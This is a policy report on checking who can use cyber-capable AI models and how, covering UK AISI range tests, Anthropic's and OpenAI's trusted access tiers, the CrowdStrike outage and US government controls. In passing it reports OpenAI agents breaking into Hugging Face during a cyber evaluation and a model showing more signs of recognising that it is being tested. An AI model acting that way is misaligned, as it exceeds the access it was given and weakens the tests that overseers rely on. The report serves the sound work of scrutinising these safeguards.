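# Verifying who holds cyber-capable AI and how it is used

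## What has to be verified, and why does it matter for cyber risk?

Some AI models can now find flaws in software, and write code that exploits them, well enough to matter to working attackers and defenders. Developers of these cyber-capable models run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users the full capabilities and block many of the same requests from everyone else. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, gives OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as examples. Most of the evidence about whether a programme works as its developer describes is on the developer's own servers. Hospitals, banks and governments run software that these models could be used to attack, and they have to decide how much of the developer's account to believe.

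### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. Suppose a program reserves 256 bytes of memory for a user's name but copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. A 300-byte name spills into the neighbouring memory, which on a poorly protected system may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. In this example, it is a name whose last bytes replace that address with one the attacker has chosen, so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, such as a line of code that checks the name's length before copying it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

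Patching a buffer overflow and exploiting it require the same analysis. Someone has to notice the missing check, work out what lies next to the reserved memory, and confirm by experiment that the overflow reaches it. Cyber work is therefore dual use. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats this as inherent, because the skill that finds a weakness for an attacker also lets a defender fix it first. Even a published patch helps both sides, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see what the maker fixed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

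The wording of a request seldom settles whether a developer should answer it. A maintainer may need a working exploit to prove that a bug is serious, and a thief may ask for the same thing in the same words. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it tightened its default restrictions on riskier requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company conceded that this hampers some legitimate vulnerability research and makes the new models less useful than their predecessor for permitted security work. Vetting users avoids this problem by basing the decision on who is asking and why, instead of on what the request says. However, an outsider usually has no direct evidence of a user's identity or purpose.

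How someone accesses the model also matters. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware and train it further to remove its refusals, and none of this will appear in the developer's logs. Most customers instead send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. This lets the developer refuse a request, record it or close the account.

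### How capable the models are

A test result is evidence about the version of a model that was tested, and a product name does not identify that version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before launch, runs many of its cyber tests on ranges. AISI defines a cyber range as a controlled, simulated network in which an AI agent works on its own through many steps towards a goal, such as a protected piece of data. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a company network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had become the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*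 reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had finished it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before.

Neither range had defenders or much defensive software, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started on an attack machine with no login credentials for the network and had to recover the stored fingerprint of an administrator's password from the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.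 The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing and building the range. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

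It is unclear how far this result carries over to real networks, because some of the test conditions favoured the models and others held them back. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team watching, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they did not have to break in. On the other hand, AISI gave the agents no human help, and said that better tooling or a larger budget could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a sensible assessment from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He said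 the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

Observers disagree somewhat about how surprising this should be. Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies support, told Congress in June that the capabilities were "on trend". He relied mainly on a software-engineering benchmark on which forecasters had expected a score of about 87% by early 2026; leading models had scored around 80% and Mythos 93%. AISI instead measured the length of cyber task that a model completes four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February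 2026 every 4.7 months. The two strongest models of the spring then beat both trends by a wide margin. A benchmark that stops at 100% has little room to show a jump, so AISI's measure seems the better guide, though it rests on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Either way, an assessment of a model's cyber capability goes out of date within months.

OpenAI's ratings changed just as quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, a cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. OpenAI explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing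 each step. On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections. In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular, a security firm, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reported that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke a fully protected target. These results are consistent with the Critical rating, which refers to "many" well-protected systems and not necessarily all, but they show how much the rating depends on judgement. The rating also can't be applied directly to other companies' models, because companies set different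 thresholds. Meta's first cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, is the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best practice, while Amazon's is material help to a moderately skilled person. The Forum found limited agreement on what "best practice" in security means.

### Systemic risk: the CrowdStrike outage

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that one failure or attack spreads through shared software, suppliers or services and disrupts many organisations at once. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a good example, partly because it involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon with small files of detection rules.

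On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the failure to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, when the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the code never looked for the missing value. A rule in the update required the code to check that value, so the software read memory past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, until someone deleted the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

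A defensive product caused the CrowdStrike outage, through the wide installation and deep privileges that made it useful for defence. An AI agent that monitored or patched thousands of networks would have similar reach and privileges, and confirming that its operator is an honest defender would not show whether the agent could fail on all of them at once. A hostile user who found a flaw in a component that many organisations share could deliberately disrupt systems as widely as CrowdStrike's file did by accident. Automation also widens the set of targets by reducing the effort each attack takes. Meserole argues that skilled attackers used to find many water utilities, clinics and local governments not worth the effort.

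### Verification, audit and accountability

Verification, audit and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Verification means establishing that a claim is true using evidence beyond the claimant's word. An audit is a structured examination of an organisation's claims and controls by an independent party. Accountability is the duty to answer for conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

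The CrowdStrike case involved verification, audit and accountability. The company had run its file through an automated validator before release, but the validator missed the error because it was built on the same false assumption, that the code would supply 21 values. Microsoft did the verification by examining crash dumps, the snapshots of memory that Windows saves as it fails, and confirming that CrowdStrike's driver had read out of bounds. CrowdStrike then hired two outside security firms to audit Falcon's code. Delta Air Lines sought accountability by suing CrowdStrike in a Georgia court, putting its losses at about $500 million.

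Any of these can happen without the others. An auditor may find good procedures without learning whether a particular customer misused the product, and a fact that everyone accepts may still have no consequences. Microsoft could do its part because the evidence was on millions of machines that CrowdStrike did not own. For a model behind an API, the nearest equivalent is the record of prompts and outputs, which the developer or the user usually holds, if it exists.

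### Five claims an outsider may want confirmed

Arguments about whether a company's AI is "under control" tend to treat several claims as one. Different parties make these claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

| Claim | Who makes it | What evidence exists | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The developer, in its risk rating and system card | The company's own tests; AISI's range results; tests by firms such as Irregular | Government institutes and outside testers, if the developer gives them the model with safeguards off |
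| Who can reach the model or its weights | The developer, and any cloud company that hosts the model | Customer lists, identity checks, access logs, security controls around the weights | An auditor or public authority with access to those records |
| What those users do with it | The user, when applying; the developer, from its monitoring | Prompts and outputs where someone has kept them; automated misuse flags; the user's own logs | The developer, an auditor of the user, or an investigator after an incident |
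| Whether the developer controls its own agents | The developer | Behavioural tests, monitoring records, incident reports, traces on other people's systems | Evaluators working inside the company, outside investigators, and anyone whose systems the agents touched |
| Whether flaws that the model finds get fixed | The finder, the developer and the software's maker | Private reports to the maker, public advisories, patches, scans of installed versions | The maker, independent researchers, and each operator for its own machines |

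Outsiders have made the most progress in verifying the claim about capability, but they still depend on the developer to provide the model and remove its safeguards. The tests may also be getting harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

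Claims about access and use are harder to verify, since little may be visible from outside. For example, on 27 November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption that turned out to be a cyber attack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not publicly identified the tools or the attackers. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the attack involved a vetted user's account, an ordinary account, or a model that anyone can download.

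Even perfect vetting of customers would not verify the claim about a developer's own agents. OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. When Astra's rating came out, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had designed its new safety work against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Such tests sample behaviour in constructed settings, so verifying what agents do in a live deployment requires records from that deployment.

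The public can eventually check claims of repair better than other claims, because patches and advisories are published. Until then, flaws are kept secret to protect everyone who runs the software, so a developer that reports thousands of discoveries may be unable to show most of them. The flaws Irregular found were still going through private disclosure when OpenAI published its results. A patch also protects only the machines that have it. The NCSC recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and found that the weaknesses involved were not new, but that the attempts were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Haigh advised patching within hours, not days. Only an organisation's own inventory, or a scan of its systems, can confirm whether it has done so.

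## How do AI companies check who gets access?

Trusted access programmes apply an idea called differential access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes it as shaping access to AI cyber capabilities to widen the gap between defenders and attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report advised tightening access as capabilities become more dangerous. A developer might release a weak model to everyone, vet the users of a stronger one, and reserve the most dangerous for a few chosen defenders. The report suggested starting with "keystone defenders", whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

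The restriction is meant to give the makers of widely used software time to fix their flaws before attackers have a comparable model, so that attackers find less to exploit. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best restricted ones by about eight months, so the head start is short. They also concede that restricting a model makes its developer's claims harder to verify.

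### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, provided they met its security requirements.

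Anthropic selected these members mainly for the importance of their software. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that leaving this choice to developers is a weakness because they lack the government's classified intelligence about threats.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocks on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Approval could be quick. One applicant, writing in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging the two schemes under the Cyber Verification Program's name.

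The merged programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfer networks |
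| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None, because each review is in depth and involves the US government |

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with eight staff wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies through Anthropic's portal with the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and a government photo ID of their own. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. If the firm has an accreditation from a body such as CREST, or a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, then one such item is enough evidence of its work. Otherwise it needs all of the following:

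- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic asks for links to sources that it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

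The firm must also attest that it has security controls, including phishing-resistant logins, devices under its control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff. These attestations are only the firm's word, but Anthropic can enforce some other conditions in software. For example, its console counts the people with access, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

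If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for full approval. Even once fully approved, it may use the model only on its own code and systems. The firm's main business is testing clients' networks, and for that it needs a second approval as a "managed service". Under this arrangement, the firm's own staff run the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

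Anthropic can also refuse a firm whose paperwork is in order. In October, it listed the factors it considers, including who an organisation's eventual customers are and the risk that a government could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement clients.

### What each tier still blocks

Anthropic prohibits some conduct in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, and mass destruction of data or devices. It also blocks Red Team users in real time from actions such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

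Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of the ten multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) compares this with a success rate of 67.6% for the same model without safeguards.

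This is the company's own test, but it is informative. The model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts, or 68%, so the Red Team safeguards made no measurable difference on these tasks. Nothing in the benchmark triggered the blocks on ransomware and similar actions. For many multistage attacks, the protection in this tier therefore comes from choosing the right users and monitoring them afterwards. The test is also weak evidence of how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work, because all the tasks were attacks.

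Specialized Access is the tier with the fewest blocks. Anthropic says it is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, and that most operators of critical infrastructure don't need it. However, Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the tier without a new review for the models they already use. It chose many of them because their code was important, which doesn't mean they have authority to test such systems.

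### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a limited pilot. It expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams around the launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI products. Ee and Kraprayoon observed in June that Anthropic had limited its strongest model to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. The two designs have looked much more alike since Anthropic's expansion in October.

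OpenAI now groups its security products under the name Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Trusted Access as the part that governs who may use them. Trusted Access has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments, including penetration testing. It reduces refusals on the Astra models too, and gives access to a specialised model called GPT-5.6 Cyber. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Both tiers are off by default, so an administrator has to turn them on for particular staff or projects.

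OpenAI's application is less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it may ask about the organisation and its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do, the workspace it will use, and "verification or trust information". It does not say which certificates or registries count. This gives OpenAI room to judge unusual cases, but would leave an auditor with fewer fixed criteria to test its decisions against. The eight-person firm could use Daybreak on a client's systems if it had explicit authorisation to test them, but could not give the client access.

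Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some have Red as an exception. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and sign in with a hardware security key. OpenAI warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, Axios reported that only a few testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's help pages on Daybreak do not mention these testers or give criteria for joining them. The pages state that some safeguards can still apply under Red, so a Red customer probably has less than full access.

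### What the checks prove

A photo ID and a selfie are good evidence of who the applicant was on the day they applied. A registration number shows that a company exists, and an email address at its domain makes it more likely that the applicant works there. Test reports and certificates show that the firm has done this kind of work before. These checks make fraud harder, because an attacker would have to steal an established firm's identity or spend a year building one.

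Purpose is much harder to prove. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The confirmation covers tests that have not happened yet, perhaps on systems the team has not yet chosen. For cloud accounts, by contrast, Anthropic requires the applicant to run a command to prove that they administer the account. A red team could in principle prove its authority over each target in a similar way, for example by placing a code on the target's website for the developer to check, but Anthropic does not list such a step among its requirements.

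The checks also have to confirm that whoever later uses the account is the person who was approved. OpenAI's hardware key helps with this. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature against a public key it stored at enrolment. The signature is tied to the website's address, so one captured by a fake login page won't work on the real site. A thief who has only the password can't get in, but a colleague who borrows the key might, and malware can take over the session after the real user signs in.

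Much professional use doesn't involve a login, because a program sends the requests. The program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic has required Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, that tier no longer accepts static or long-lived keys. Short-lived credentials still identify a machine or an account, not a person.

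Checks made before approval cannot establish what a user will do later. An employee can become dishonest, or an intruder can take over the firm's network. Both companies therefore keep some control after approval, and Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, with some exemptions, so that it can look for misuse.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 22 April that a small number of users in a private online forum, who were outside the programme, had gained access to Mythos Preview. A source told Bloomberg that they got in just as Anthropic announced its plans and had kept using the model since. The source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

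PYMNTS does not explain how the group got in. They may have used a real partner's credentials, in which case Anthropic had approved the account but not the people using it. Or they may have bypassed the accounts, which would be an access control failure that identity checks could not have prevented. Either way, choosing trustworthy partners was not enough. The live demonstration suggests that the group still had access about two weeks after the launch, either because Anthropic had not noticed them or because it had not managed to remove them.

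The source also said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group had access, but it is no evidence of how they used it. An investigator would need the record of their prompts to check that. The public learned of the breach because somebody chose to tell a journalist, and nobody can count on that happening.

### Access through resellers and other platforms

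Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud service or product. Anthropic still does the vetting itself in these cases. Customers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud accounts to Anthropic's portal and apply there. Users of third-party coding tools apply through the same portal, using an enrolment link from the tool's maker, but only for Defense or Red Team Access. OpenAI also requires its own approval for customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and it forbids them to resell or proxy their access.

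A developer that sells through another company's platform loses some oversight, even if it vets the customers itself. Anthropic's programme normally requires that a person be able to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock does not yet support. For now, Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention, so it keeps less evidence of what these customers do. OpenAI seems to have had a similar worry about GPT-5.4-Cyber. Botcrawl, a minor security site, paraphrases OpenAI as saying that access through third-party platforms might come with limits, because it can see less about who is using the model on those platforms and why.

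A developer can enforce a ban on resale only if it notices breaches. If an approved firm forwarded a stranger's requests through its own account, the requests would carry the firm's credentials and pass the identity check. The developer might still notice unusual topics or an unusual number of requests.

Anthropic also plans to serve customers who need the results more than the model through partners' products. These would run Claude Mythos 5 in the background and return only a defined output, such as a patch or a security alert, so a customer of a patching tool would have no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic set out the plans in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), which argued that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly.

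Access through a partner's product is probably the most practical way to reach a small hospital, which may have nobody qualified to run a cyber-capable model. The dual-use problem remains, because an attacker can submit code they don't own, such as a copy of an open-source program, and get back a list of its flaws. The partner also becomes responsible for checking who the final customer is, so the developer's assurance is only as good as the partner's checks. Anthropic does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

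### Should the law require identity checks?

Anthropic and OpenAI set these rules themselves and can change them. Banks, by contrast, must by law confirm who a customer is and what they want the service for, both before and during the relationship, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

The main argument for placing a similar duty on AI developers is that an attacker rejected by one company can apply to a less careful one, and every company has a commercial reason to approve doubtful customers. A law could set a minimum standard and require companies to keep the evidence behind each approval for a regulator to inspect. Inspections would let the regulator check whether a company follows its own published criteria, which outsiders currently have little means of confirming.

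In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against imposing know-your-customer (KYC) checks broadly. It accepted them where a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. The dispute is therefore about how capable a system must be before checks are required, and how much information those checks should generate.

Cato's main evidence is the record of American banks, which must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Cato says that in a single year the regime cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because other agencies also use the reports and a count of investigations leaves out crimes that people decided not to attempt. Checking a customer once, before lifting a safeguard, is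 also more like the check a bank makes when it opens an account than like reporting every deposit. Still, Congress found in 2001 that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement, and an AI rule that required a report on every suspicious prompt could easily cause the same problem.

Vague categories are a more serious problem. "Cyber-related activity" could include penetration testing, vulnerability research or routine patching, and a company that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every borderline case. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring checks when a company removes a model's safeguards, instead of when a customer works on a particular subject. A customer would then need a check to get a model that writes exploits, but not to have an ordinary model review their own code. The details would still change too often for a statute. In late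 November, for example, OpenAI changed which Blue customers could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra. A law would probably have to state the principle and let a regulator keep the details up to date.

Cato also argues that self-disclosure can't distinguish a hospital's security team from a ransomware gang typing the same prompt to map a network, because the gang will lie. But identical prompts are the reason to vet users, and lying is harder when the evidence comes from a third party, such as an accreditation body or a public registry. A gang could still hijack a real firm's account or split its work between several providers to avoid detection, so these checks make misuse harder but can't rule it out.

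Cato's strongest objection concerns privacy. Anyone who stole records of what thousands of companies are testing, and where they have found weaknesses, would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists who knew that someone was cataloguing their questions might stop asking, or move to foreign or open-weight models that no American company can monitor. A rule could require developers to keep proof of their customers' identities without building a central archive of how those customers use the models. That would protect customers but leave less evidence for later investigations of misuse.

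Identity checks can deter researchers even when no law requires them. An independent researcher who does not want to hand over a passport already has to use general models with tighter default restrictions. Smaller firms also have fewer staff to handle the paperwork, and Cato expects heavy compliance costs to favour large AI companies over start-ups.

Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. These are all worth having, but they can be combined with identity checks, and a long trial of them alone would use up much of the head start that restricted access is supposed to provide. If open-weight models catch up in about eight months, a KYC duty is most valuable for the newest capabilities and steadily loses value as similar ones become free to download. This supports a narrow duty on the highest tiers, with regular review of what belongs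 in them. The case for identifying everyone who uses AI for security work is much weaker.

### Who can see the membership lists?

Neither company publishes a full list of members on its programme pages. The public knows the names of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners, but only the approximate number of other members. Some other names have come out piecemeal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Some members announce themselves, as a security vendor did in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. There is no official register of members to confirm such announcements, although Anthropic expects applicants to prove their own credentials with links to official registers.

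Governments outside the United States have had trouble too. In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. An agency in that position could not easily tell which hospitals or power companies in its country had the model and which needed help.

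Some secrecy is reasonable, because thieves could use a public list of members to choose whose credentials to steal. But that risk does not justify keeping the list from everyone. A developer could show the full list in confidence to an auditor or a public authority, and publish the number of members by tier, country and sector. Outsiders could then at least see whether access was reaching the organisations the programme was meant to protect.

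## What can governments see and decide about access?

Most governments find out who has a cyber-capable model as everyone else does, by asking the developer or reading the news. The United States, home to both Anthropic and OpenAI, has gone further. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 invites developers to let US agencies test their most capable models early and help choose the first outside users. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide.

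### How Section 3 works

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the process. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones.

Suppose a company is developing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, and decides to take part. The process would run as follows:

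1. The company asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose content is secret.
2. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes a classified threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessment with the company "as appropriate".
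3. If the model qualifies, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The 30 days of government access come before the first partners get the model, rather than before the public launch. A company that planned a two-month trial with partners would therefore show the government its model about three months before the public launch. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

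Taking part is voluntary. Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow that. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the voluntary approach.

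When a developer does take part, the government can test the model's abilities itself and knows who the first users are. It may not learn what those users do with the model, because Section 3 does not provide for any record of their use. The section also leaves open what the agencies should do with any software flaws they find during their 30 days. This matters to foreign software makers because the NSA's intelligence work can benefit from unfixed flaws.

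Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the tests. But Ropes & Gray, a US law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. OpenAI publishes the wording of its Critical threshold, so outsiders can argue about whether a test result meets it. They can't do this with the NSA's threshold, or check whether the agency treats two companies' models the same way.

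The government's view could also be incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the process would concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems, where attackers may target them.

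Joint selection of partners also raises a question of fairness. Early access is commercially valuable, but a security firm that missed out could not use the order to challenge the decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role could be turned against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was suing to overturn the label.

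### The June 2026 restriction

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had extra safeguards, including in cybersecurity (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

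*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The checks in its trusted access programmes would not have helped much because they cover a small number of applicants, while Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The power comes from Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says that the bureau had used these letters to block sales of advanced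 chips to China, but that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Commerce's letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. That makes it an odd basis for a ban on every foreign national, and Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

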